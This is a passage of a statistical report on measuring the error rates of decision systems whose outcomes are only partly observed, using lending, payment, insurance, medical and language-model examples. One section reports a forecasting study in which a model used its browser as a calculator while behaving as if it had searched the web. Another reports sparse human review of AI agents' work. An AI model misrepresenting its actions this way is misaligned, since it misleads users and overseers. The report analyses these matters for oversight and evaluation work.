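In a simulation with 10,000 items, 1,000 records from a policy that chose among the ten most promising items were as informative as 100,000 records from uniform choice. The comparison particularly favours the focused policy, because the target policy also chose among ten top items. When predictions are less reliable, the paper recommends pulling them towards their average before setting the probabilities, because treating noisy predictions as exact inflates the variance. It also finds that simple rules that choose promising items more often, without excluding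 the rest, can come close to the optimum.

For a music service, the most informative recommendations are also the ones that users like. A payment company has no such luck, because the releases that tell it about blocked payments expose it to fraud. Its problem is to get the most precise error rate for a given expected loss. The same kind of calculation makes the ideal release probability proportional to

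√(share of legitimate payments / expected loss per release)

Suppose half of the blocked payments just above the threshold are legitimate, compared with 1% of those with the highest scores, and that frauds in both groups cost the same. The formula then gives payments near the threshold about ten times the chance of release. If the company releases 10% of them, it should release about 1% of the highest-scoring payments. A ratio of a thousand or more prevents little additional fraud and produces the unstable estimates that Manapat describes.

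### What a risky acceptance buys

Consider again the lender with 10,000 applications, whose officers refuse 2,000. Its model is wrong about 880 of the people who received loans. Suppose it is also wrong about 300 of those refused, so that its true error rate is 11.8%, and that 10% of refused applicants would default. A default loses €2,000 and a repaid loan earns €100. If the lender grants loans to refused applicants at random, it can expect these results:

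| Share of refusals overturned | Extra loans | Expected defaults | Net cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | €0 | Range of 20 points |
| 5% | 100 | 10 | €11,000 | 0.75 points |
| 20% | 400 | 40 | €44,000 | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 1,000 | 100 | €110,000 | 0.17 points |

The first 100 loans give the lender by far the most information for the money. They narrow the error rate, which could otherwise be anywhere from 8.8% to 28.8%, to within about 1.5 points either way. After that, halving the uncertainty costs roughly four times as much. A lender that only wants to know whether its model's error rate is nearer 12% or 20% can stop early, but one that needs to detect a half-point change between two years may find the cost too high.

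The lender also has to wait for outcomes. Manapat allows about 60 days for cardholders to notice and dispute fraud, and the credit supplier's accounts took 12 months to classify as good or bad. If the model or the applicants change in the meantime, the lender will have paid for a precise but outdated estimate of the error rate.

### When it would be wrong to randomize

These sums leave out harm to other people. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random borrowers fell at least three months behind on a loan that a scoring model might have refused them. Some of the others benefited from a loan they could not otherwise have had, and the lender gained information from both groups. Releasing a fraudulent payment can also harm the business that sold the goods, which had no part in the decision but, Manapat notes, usually bears the loss after a dispute. A company that releases blocked payments to measure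 its model has a good reason to cover that loss itself.

Randomly releasing defendants whom a judge considers dangerous is much harder to justify. No budget for deliberate errors can compensate the victim of a violent crime, who never agreed to take part. Randomly detaining people would also be wrong, and it would not help estimate the error rate, because detention hides the outcome. A trial that randomizes only the advice avoids both problems because a person still makes each decision. For the same reason, it yields only bounds on the error rate of the AI alone, not an exact figure. In medicine, randomly withholding an alert may only mean that a patient has a blood test the doctor had already ordered, but withholding a treatment known to work could kill the patient.

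How much randomness is acceptable depends on both the average cost and the worst plausible outcome of a single case. A lender might cap randomly approved loans at a small amount, and a payment company might exclude very large payments. These limits are reasonable, but they remove overlap for the excluded cases.

### Randomizing only near the threshold

A common compromise is to randomize only the borderline cases, where a wrong acceptance seems least likely to do harm. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* describes a trial in which a Philippine bank used randomized credit scoring to study the effects of small loans. The borrowers in the trial were only marginally creditworthy by the bank's standards. As with Mercari's coupons, the results apply directly only to people near the cut-off.

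Suppose the lender in the example gives each of the 500 refused applicants closest to its cut-off a 20% chance of a loan, and gives the other 1,500 no chance. It makes 100 extra loans and estimates from them that its model misjudged 60 of the 500. The model's overall error rate is then between 9.4% and 24.4%, plus or minus a small sampling error. The range is still 15 points wide because 15% of all applicants had no chance of a loan, and more loans near the cut-off would not narrow it.

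If the lender had instead spread the same 100 loans evenly over all 2,000 refused applicants, its estimate would have been unbiased, with a standard error of 0.75 points. Even after starting near the cut-off, it can still get an unbiased estimate by giving each of the other 1,500 applicants a 5% chance of a loan. That means about 75 more loans, probably with more defaults among them, and brings the standard error to 0.69 points.

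## Random audits of the cases nobody reviewed

Unlike a lender, the insurer can find its unrecorded outcomes by opening files. It can keep its confidence threshold, settle every claim as before, and then draw an audit sample, a random sample of cases that would otherwise go unchecked.

### Auditing 2,000 accepted claims

Suppose the insurer draws 2,000 of its 80,000 accepted claims at random, and reviewers find that the system was wrong on 20 of them. Each audited claim represents 40 accepted claims, so the estimate is 800 errors among accepted claims. Reviewers have already found 4,000 errors among the escalated claims, so the estimated total is 4,800 errors in 100,000 claims, or 4.8%. This is inverse propensity weighting again, with a weight of 1 for escalated claims and 40 for audited ones, and it is unbiased for the same reason the insurer's earlier lottery was.

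The error rate among accepted claims has a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 / 2,000), or 0.22 percentage points, so its 95% interval is 0.56% to 1.44%. Accepted claims are four-fifths of the total, and the insurer knows the error rate among the rest exactly, so the 95% interval for the overall error rate is about 4.4% to 5.2%. Without the audit, the overall rate could have been anywhere from 4% to 84%.

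The audit estimates much less precisely how well escalation works. The best estimate is that the system escalated 4,000 of its 4,800 errors, or 83%. But an error rate of 0.56% to 1.44% among accepted claims means 450 to 1,150 missed errors, so the share escalated could be from 78% to 90%. To estimate that share to within 2 percentage points, the insurer would have to audit about 15,000 accepted claims.

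The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how many errors the audit finds. If it finds k errors, the standard error is roughly the estimated rate divided by √k, or 22% of the rate for 20 errors and 10% for 100. At an error rate of 1%, reviewers have to review about 10,000 files to find 100 errors. At 0.1%, they would need about 100,000, which is more accepted claims than this insurer has.

A random sample of 2,000 claims out of 80 million would give almost the same standard error as 2,000 out of 80,000, but the sample needs to come from a list of all the claims the estimate is meant to cover. *RSI-Prime* (2026) describes an audit in which two human annotators independently checked 400 records, drawn at random from a collection of decisions that had been identified in source messages. The paper points out that this audit cannot show how many decisions the identification step missed,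 because a missed decision has no record to sample. Similarly, an insurer that drew its audit only from escalated claims would miss the errors in claims that were never escalated.

### When the audit finds no errors

If reviewers open n files and find nothing wrong, the estimated error rate is zero and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd. A better approach is to work out how high the true rate could be before a clean audit became unlikely. With an error rate of p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

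p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean audit of 300 files puts the error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and a clean audit of 2,000 puts it below 0.15%. For the insurer, 0.15% would be 120 missed errors, so escalation would have caught at least 97% of the total. Showing that fewer than one accepted claim in 10,000 is wrong would take 30,000 clean files.

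An audit of 300 files, the smallest the rule allows for showing that the error rate is below 1%, will often fail to show this even if the true rate is 0.5%. At that rate, the audit has only a 22% chance of finding no errors. One error raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 files, and two errors raise it to 6.3/n, or 2.1%.

### What medicine learned about rare misses

The share of errors that escalation catches corresponds to a medical test's sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the test detects. The standard correction for verification bias, by Begg and Greenes, puts the reweighting in Alonzo's example into a formula:

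sensitivity = P(T+) × P(D | T+) / [ P(T+) × P(D | T+) + P(T−) × P(D | T−) ]

where T+ and T− are positive and negative test results and D means that the patient has the disease. The shares of positive and negative results come from all patients, and the disease rates come only from verified ones.

Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients who have a scan, 100 have abnormal results. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Applying the biopsy results to all 500 patients gives about 67 cancers among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%. Specificity,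 the share of people without cancer who have normal scans, rises from 58% to 91%.

The correction removes the bias, but the result depends heavily on those 5 patients:

| Cancers found in 40 biopsies after normal scans | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

In a study of 500 people, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the estimated sensitivity from 77% to 87%, a change that chance could easily produce. The 95% interval for 5 cancers in 40 biopsies is 4% to 27%, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 38% to 80%.

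Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. One study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer verified 122 of 435 women, found no missed cases, and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have reduced that to 70%. The estimate from a heart-scan study with 32 missed cases was much more stable. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and it would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

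They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease, using a test with a true AUROC of 0.750. In each run they verified some of the people, with a probability that rose with the test result, and then applied the correction. The table summarises 2,000 runs of each design:

| People verified | Chance of verification, from lowest to highest test results | Middle 95% of corrected AUROCs | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
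|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.728 to 0.774 | 95% |
| 60% | 16% to 95% | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
| 30% | 3% to 74% | 0.677 to 0.813 | 89% |
| 10% | 0.6% to 34% | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 10% | 6% to 14% | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | 0% to 100% | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

With 10% of people verified in the usual pattern, the corrected AUROC averaged 0.758, so the correction had little bias. But five runs on the same 5,000 people gave 0.690, 0.852, 0.550, 0.812 and 0.790, and any of these could have been the published result.

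In the last two rows, which are the most useful for planning an audit, verifying 500 people spread fairly evenly over the test results gave much better estimates than verifying 3,000 people of whom hardly any had low results. An insurer that already reviews all its escalated claims will therefore learn far more from reviewing a modest number of accepted claims than from reviewing the escalated ones more carefully.

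The same problem affects algorithms that search health records for patients with a particular disease. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, give an example in which an algorithm labels 100 patients as having the disease and 1,000 as not. Reviewers read 50 charts from each group and find 1 false alarm and 3 missed cases. The correction lowers sensitivity from 94.2% to 62.0% but raises the overall error rate only from 4.0% to 5.6%.

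Bhasin and colleagues give a 95% interval of 55% to 68% for the corrected sensitivity, which is too narrow for an estimate based on 3 missed cases. Their own interval for the accuracy of negative labels, 83.8% to 97.9%, corresponds to between 21 and 162 missed cases among the 1,000 patients, so the sensitivity could be from 38% to 82%.

A more elaborate correction is unlikely to help with this. In *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) compared two new methods with several older ones and found that the new ones performed about as well as the Begg and Greenes correction. But their simulations verified 40% of negative results on average. They also discarded any dataset with an empty cell in its four-cell table, which excludes the case where reviewers find no missed errors and the correction is least reliable.

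### Choosing which files to audit

An auditor who can guess where the errors are should look there more often. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, illustrates why with 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about 2 defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. In a stratified sample, the analyst draws separately from each kind of item, here routine, borderline and defective, and then reweights the results to match the real proportions.

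For a fixed number of checks, the most precise estimate of the overall error rate comes from Neyman allocation. The number of checks in each group, or stratum, should be proportional to

(number of cases in the stratum) × √( p × (1 − p) )

where p is the error rate in that stratum. If checks cost more in some strata than in others, the auditor divides this by the square root of the cost.

If, as in the earlier example, a model can identify a risky tenth of the accepted claims that contains four-fifths of the missed errors, that tenth is 8,000 claims with an error rate of 8%. The other 72,000 have a rate of 0.22%. The formula assigns about 780 of the 2,000 audits to the risky tenth and 1,220 to the rest. The standard error of the overall error rate falls from 0.18 to 0.12 percentage points, about the same as with a simple random audit of 4,100 claims.

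The exact split matters little near the optimum. Auditing 1,000 claims from each group also gives a standard error of about 0.12 points. Auditing in proportion to size, with 200 from the risky tenth and 1,800 from the rest, gives 0.17 points, which is barely better than not stratifying. Auditing too many claims from the risky tenth is worse than not stratifying. With 1,900 audits there and only 100 elsewhere, the standard error is 0.34 points, because each error found in the larger group then counts as 720 errors in the estimate.

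The formula requires the error rates that the audit is meant to estimate, so in practice auditors work in two waves. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) applies this to LinkedIn records labelled by a language model, where the aim is to correct a later statistical analysis rather than to estimate an error rate. In the first wave, people read 350 records blind and found 62 that the model had missed and 8 that it had wrongly flagged. Missed records seemed to cause 91% of the bias in the analysis, so the procedure assigned the whole second wave to unflagged records. With a location rule added to the model's labels, the estimated share was 51% (interval 13% to 84%), and the procedure used Neyman allocation to divide the second wave between flagged and unflagged records.

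A pilot audit can be too small to guide the second wave. In one of the paper's synthetic tests, missed records caused only 12% of the bias, but a pilot of 400 records included 4 of them and produced an estimate of 45%. With 1,500 records, the estimate was 21%. When the pilot is inconclusive, continuing to sample both groups is a sensible precaution, because an auditor who stops sampling one group too early can't discover the mistake.

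### Adding automatic labels

The insurer could also have a second AI model read all 80,000 accepted claims and flag those that look wrong. The share it flags is not the error rate, because it raises false alarms and misses some errors. Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample of human labels to measure the model's average mistake and subtract it:

error rate ≈ share flagged among all claims − (share flagged in the audit − share wrong in the audit)

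*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and proved that its confidence intervals are valid without assumptions about the model that supplies the labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate of a simple rate is unbiased at any sample size. For a random audit, the formula is the doubly robust estimator, using the second model's flags as the outcome model.

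Suppose the second model flags 80% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones. It then flags 640 of the 800 wrong answers and 792 of the 79,200 right ones, which is 1.79% of all claims. In an audit of 2,000 claims, the model flags about 36 and reviewers find 20 wrong. The model therefore overcounts by about 0.8 percentage points, and subtracting this from 1.79% gives the correct rate of 1%.

Yet this estimate is slightly less precise than one that ignores the flags. Its variance depends on how often the model and the reviewers disagree. They disagree on 1.19% of claims (0.99% false alarms and 0.2% missed errors), but only 1% of claims are wrong, so the correction adds more noise than the flags remove. When errors are rare, this is likely even with a fairly good model.

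*PPI++* (2023) solves the problem by multiplying the automatic labels by a number λ, which the method chooses from the data. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original formula. Here the best value is about 0.44. The table compares four ways to use 2,000 human checks:

| Method | Standard error of the overall error rate |
|---|---|
| Simple random audit | 0.18 points |
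| Random audit plus flags, λ = 1 | 0.19 points |
| Random audit plus flags, λ = 0.44 | 0.14 points |
| Audit stratified by flag, with Neyman allocation | 0.09 points |

In the stratified audit, reviewers check about 335 of the 1,432 flagged claims and 1,665 of the others. This audit does best because it uses the flags to choose which claims reviewers check. Prediction-powered inference is more useful when the human labels already exist.

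When automatic labels cover every case, the tuned method reduces the number of human checks needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the automatic and human labels. In the example this fraction is 0.35, so about 1,300 audits with the flags would be as informative as 2,000 without them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives sample-size formulas for such studies and warns that researchers who count automatic labels as human ones will collect too few human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) addresses the same planning problem for ratings by language models. It accepts replacing human judgment in some low-stakes settings but keeps expert ratings as the standard for matters such as safety and mental health.

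The second model must not be trained on the audited claims, because that would make the intervals too narrow, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. The same rule applies to the doubly robust estimator's outcome model. A second model that resembles the first is a smaller problem. If it misses the same errors, its flags save little work, but the human labels still keep the estimate unbiased.

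### Reviewers who make mistakes

All these calculations assume that reviewers are right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which simulates partial audits on multiple-choice tests with known answers, acknowledges that it does not fully model mistakes in human labels. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) assumes that an auditor always corrects an error. It aims to audit as few decisions as possible while limiting the errors that remain after review. For the insurer, those remaining errors would be the 0.8% of all claims that are wrong and unreviewed, whereas the system's true error rate is 4.8%.

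When errors are rare, even careful reviewers can distort the result. If θ is the true error rate, the apparent rate is

(share of wrong answers that reviewers recognise) × θ + (share of right answers that they call wrong) × (1 − θ)

Suppose reviewers recognise every wrong answer but also call 1% of right answers wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, they report about 2% (1% + 0.99%). Among 2,000 audited claims, they mark the 20 real errors and about 20 right answers as wrong. The insurer's estimate for all claims rises from 4.8% to 5.6%, and escalation appears to have caught 72% of the errors instead of 83%. As with a wrong log, more data would not correct these figures.

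The insurer can solve the equation for θ if it knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake, but a small change in the false-alarm rate can change the answer a lot. If the apparent rate is 2% and reviewers recognise every error, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% implies a true rate of 1.5%, while a false-alarm rate of 1.5% implies a true rate of 0.5%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 claims that the system is known to have answered correctly.

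Sending only the 40 claims marked wrong to a second reviewer is cheaper, and the second reviewer can clear most of the false alarms if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. But because the second reviewer doesn't see the other 1,960 files, this check can only lower the estimated error rate. A few of those files should therefore go to the second reviewer as well.

Reviewers who can see the AI's answer may also defer to it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a trial in which 86% of people's choices matched the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. That figure doesn't show how many would have chosen the same option without the agent, but even moderate deference would seriously bias an audit. If reviewers approved half of the wrong answers they saw, they would find 10 errors in 2,000 claims instead of 20. The estimated overall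 error rate would be 4.4%, with an interval from 4.2% to 4.6% that excludes the true rate.

Besides having reviewers decide before they see the system's answer, an insurer can hold them accountable for their decisions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable checked more and deferred less to automation. The insurer can also mix in claims whose right answer it already knows. Pistillo and colleagues point to American precedents. Airport screeners see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples without being told the known results. These tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

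Some files may remain unresolved because a document is missing or a customer does not reply. If reviewers find 20 errors but cannot settle 100 of the 2,000 claims, the error rate among accepted claims could be from 1% to 6%, and the overall rate from 4.8% to 8.8%. These ranges are far wider than the sampling error, so finishing those 100 files would narrow the estimate more than opening another 2,000. Replacing the unresolved files with easier ones would bring selective labels back into the audit.

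### How much AI companies review

Pinterest follows the design described here, randomly auditing items its filter passes and logging the probabilities. The reviews that AI companies have reported for their own agents differ from this design. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the companies' disclosures that people at OpenAI review between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' work. At Anthropic, people review about 50 transcripts a week, or roughly 0.0001% or less of agent activity on its most-used internal platform. IT Brief UK reports a consistent count for OpenAI, with about 1,000 conversations sent for review out of tens of millions over five months. Many of the conversations sent for review came from the company's deliberate tests.

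There is too much material to review in full. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code but receiving fewer human review comments per line. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes oversight of agents as one of three things that AI developers should measure for the public.

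A random sample can give an unbiased estimate even if it covers only a tiny share of cases. Reviewing 50 randomly chosen transcripts a week would add up to 2,600 in a year. If none of them had a problem, the rule of three would put the rate of problems below about 0.12%. On a platform with 50 million transcripts a week, that could still mean up to about 58,000 with problems each week, which may not be reassuring. Showing that fewer than one transcript in a million has a problem would require 3 million randomly chosen transcripts with no problems.

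But the companies reviewed these cases because something had flagged them, so, like the insurer's escalated claims, they provide no information about problems that went unflagged. If a company set aside even 10 of its 50 weekly reviews for a random sample of unflagged transcripts and found no problems in a year, it could put an upper limit of about 0.6% on the rate of problems among unflagged transcripts, provided that its reviewers would recognise a problem.

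## Usage logs of language models and agents

An insurer that replaces its claims system can run the new one on last year's claims and compare its answers with the decisions reviewers already made. This works because the system can only answer "pay" or "refuse". If the system instead writes a letter explaining the decision to the customer, the new system will almost never write the same letter as the old one, so a reviewer's verdict on the old letter doesn't show whether the new letter is right.

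Most logs of chatbots and agents record outcomes for only some cases. (An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for example by searching the web or running code.) A typical log contains the user's request, the model's response and occasionally a rating. One advantage over court or lender records is that a developer can run a model on a stored request any number of times, though somebody still has to score each new response.

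### Rerunning a model on stored conversations

OpenAI has used such reruns to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take a random sample of conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Another model grades these responses and, after release, grades the new model's real conversations to check the forecast.

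The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that no rate would change. The worst forecast was for a model using its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

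To find the cause of such misses, the researchers also reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any difference between the rerun rate and the real rate comes from the rerun setup, because the model and the users' requests are the same. Most of the largest errors came from the setup. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

A grader that missed half of all misbehaviour would miss it in both the forecast and the real conversations, so the two rates would still agree, but both would be too low. The sample leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates may not hold for them. Jarmak adds that a replay of old work omits anything the system rejected before it entered the queue.

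### When users choose the model

Many services offer several models, and the log then contains each model's results only on the requests it received. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that sends harder questions to a larger model, which makes that model look worse than it is. If unconfoundedness and overlap hold, an analyst can correct for this by weighting. But when users choose the model themselves, they have reasons that no log contains, so unconfoundedness may not hold.

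Suppose half of all readers like concise summaries and half like detailed ones. A model that writes concise summaries satisfies 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, so it would fail 30% of all readers. But readers choose which model to use, and 80% of those who choose this one like concise summaries. It satisfies 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the readers who choose it, so its failure rate in the log is 18%.

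In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) work out what is needed to correct this. They combine three sources of data. The usage log is large, but users chose which models to use. A small experiment assigns models to users at random and scores the outputs. A simulator, consisting of the stored requests and the models themselves, produces any model's output for any request.

Let x be the request, a the model, m its output and y the score, which is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. The experiment supplies the average score of each output:

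r(x, m) = E[ y | x, m, in the experiment ]

The simulator then supplies the outputs over which to average:

error rate of model a on request x = average of r(x, m) over outputs m that model a gives to x

Averaging this over all requests gives the model's true error rate. In the example, equal numbers of both kinds of reader see the concise summary under random assignment, so r is 30%.

Their theorem is that the experiment and the simulator together identify the error rate, whatever the reasons for users' choices in the log. The log only makes the estimate more precise. The proof needs five assumptions. First, the experiment assigns models at random. Second, a user's unrecorded traits do not affect the output once the request and the model are fixed. These two assumptions ensure that the people who see a given output in the experiment are typical of everyone who makes that request. Third,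 a given user scores a given output the same way in the experiment as in ordinary use. Fourth, the simulator gives each output as often as the deployed model would, and gives only outputs of a kind that the experiment has scored. Fifth, the experiment's requests come from the same population as the requests of interest.

The assumption about users' traits fails in conversations. A reader who likes detail asks for more of it, and her request affects the next output. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore limit the result to single responses from a model that keeps no memory of the user.

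If a model took part in the experiment, its average score there is already an unbiased estimate. The simulator makes the estimate more precise, because a scored summary from one model is also evidence about similar summaries from others. This matters when scores are scarce, for example when 20 models share 100 scores and each has only about five of its own.

Jin and Syrgkanis tested this with 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarizing systems. A language model scored one stored summary for each pair of article and system, and they invented four types of user who valued faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness differently. They drew artificial logs and experiments from this pool. The table compares four of their six methods. Regret is how far the recommended system falls short of the best one for an article. The last column shows how much each method's regret exceeded that of the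 best method, averaged over 48 settings.

| Method | Typical error in a system's average score (scale 0 to 1) | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.048 | 7.9% |
| Log and experiment pooled | 0.048 | 4.8% |
| Experiment only | 0.084 | 8.8% |
| Experiment, using features learned from the log | 0.020 | 77.6% |

Average scores are the equivalent of an error rate here, and the method that estimated them best was the worst at choosing a system for each article. The figures in the middle column come from a log of 20,000 records and experiments with 100, 200 or 800 scores. The error of the estimate based on the experiment alone fell from 0.109 with 100 scores to 0.060 with 800. Adding a doubly robust correction roughly doubled this error on average, because the correction relies on each system's own few scores.

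The log was most useful for choosing systems when the experiment was very small. With 2,000 log records and 20 experimental scores, regret was 0.0128 using the log alone and 0.0170 using the experiment alone. With 200 scores, the experiment alone did slightly better than the log, with a regret of 0.0121. These differences are small. With 20 scores, the experiment-only method's regret was 0.0140 instead of 0.0170 in the runs with a larger log, presumably by chance, since that method ignores the log.

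Their other test used real software patches that coding agents wrote for issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each patch's score depended on whether it fixed the issue and on its size, locality and focus on the issue. The method with features learned from the log did well when fixing the issue had little weight, but methods that used the log's outcomes directly did better once that weight passed about 0.25. The learned features explained 35% of the variation in the score when fixing the issue had no weight, but only 8% when it had full weight. They therefore help least with estimating an error rate, which depends mainly on whether the patches work.

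Both tests used artificial logs, in which no real user chose a model. These logs contain only the kinds of confounding that the researchers put there. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomized trial.

### Ratings from a few users

Most users never rate a response, and those who do are often unhappy. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 20 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, and that these ratings are always correct. All three of these explanations fit the records exactly:

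| Share of good responses | Share of good responses that users rate | Share of bad responses that users rate |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 6% | 6% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 40% |

The true error rate could be 67%, 20% or 10%, depending on how much more readily users rate a bad response than a good one. More conversations would not help determine this. With no assumption about it, the error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 98%.

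In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) start with a prior, an assumption about users' rating habits that the data then update. They sort conversations by topic, estimate the quality within each topic, and weight the topics by how common they are. To test the method, they simulated ratings on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, and treated GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. The method's error was 4 to 13 points with an informative prior on users' rating habits and 22 to 33 points with vague priors.

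The prior must contain some judgment about how unhappy users behave, because the feedback counts in the example fit an error rate of 10% as well as one of 67%. The paper describes the prior as two facts that any operator can get from its own feedback, the rate of thumbs-up and the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up, but these are the same counts. An operator would have to get the judgment about unhappy users from elsewhere, perhaps by asking a random sample of users for a rating. The paper also cites a deployment where the correction changed measured quality from 34% to 83%, but that figure comes from the same researchers' earlier account of the method, so it doesn't independently confirm that the method works.

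An automatic judge could rate every response, but it may miss errors that users notice. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise their responses with and without the user's feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed the user's problem more often, yet language-model judges frequently preferred the revisions made without it. Judging more examples does not correct such faults without unbiased human labels, a point Frauen and colleagues make about a judge that favours long responses.

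### Why weights fail over long tasks

Inverse propensity weighting requires the probability of each action the system took. For a text, this is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. Many logs omit these probabilities, and companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal them. Even exact probabilities are of little use for long outputs.

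The weight of an agent's run is the product, over all its steps, of the new agent's probability of taking the logged action divided by the old agent's. If the new agent is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 50 logged actions, the weight is

1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100

If it is 0.8 times as likely at every step, the weight is 0.000014. Two agents that differ slightly at each step can give a whole run very different probabilities.

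Most runs contain a mixture of such steps. Suppose the old agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Each ratio is then 1.2 or 0.8, and the weights average 1, as they should. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted runs would be as informative. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) gives the formula:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

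The squared ratio averages 1.04 at each step, so 1,000 runs of 50 steps give about as much information as 1,000 / 1.04⁵⁰ = 141 runs. With 100 steps, they give about as much as 20. The estimate is still unbiased, but a developer would need a very large log to make it precise enough to use.

Researchers who train language models have the same problem. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance grows exponentially with the length of the text, and that running a model on different serving software can change its probabilities enough to require weights. Some training methods avoid the product by weighting each token separately. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that these weights give more stable estimates, but of a different quantity. A developer who used them to estimate an error rate would reduce the variance but introduce bias.

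### A health coach with seven users

One way to keep weights manageable is to evaluate a few simple decisions instead of whole texts. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this with a chatbot that analyzed data from wearable devices. They evaluated only whether the chatbot used a tool (web search, code or email) and whether its reply was concise or detailed. Seven students took part and rated 280 of 350 replies from one to five stars.

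The chatbot had not logged the probabilities of its decisions, so the researchers estimated them with a model fitted to the log. They capped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of replies. They used self-normalized weighting for an objective score that depended mostly on whether tools worked. For satisfaction, they used a doubly robust estimator with a further correction for unrated replies.

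| Rule | Objective score | Satisfaction | Combined score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Simple rules, adjusted for health literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool had the highest combined score, although it did worse than never using one on both of the other measures. The combined score gives tool outcomes more weight for users with high health literacy, so this result seems to depend on weights that the researchers chose. The interval for always using a tool also overlaps the other three.

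Ozolcer and Bae emphasize differences between users. For people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. But they divide seven people into four groups, so at least one group has at most one member, and the estimates may describe individuals rather than types of user.

The reconstructed probabilities for tool use were also off by about 16 percentage points on average, enough to distort the weights badly. Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge this and the small, narrow sample, and they don't claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations. They still consider the method stable enough to guide changes to the chatbot. That seems optimistic, since they never tried any of the four rules on users to check the estimates.

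### Borrowing labels from similar responses

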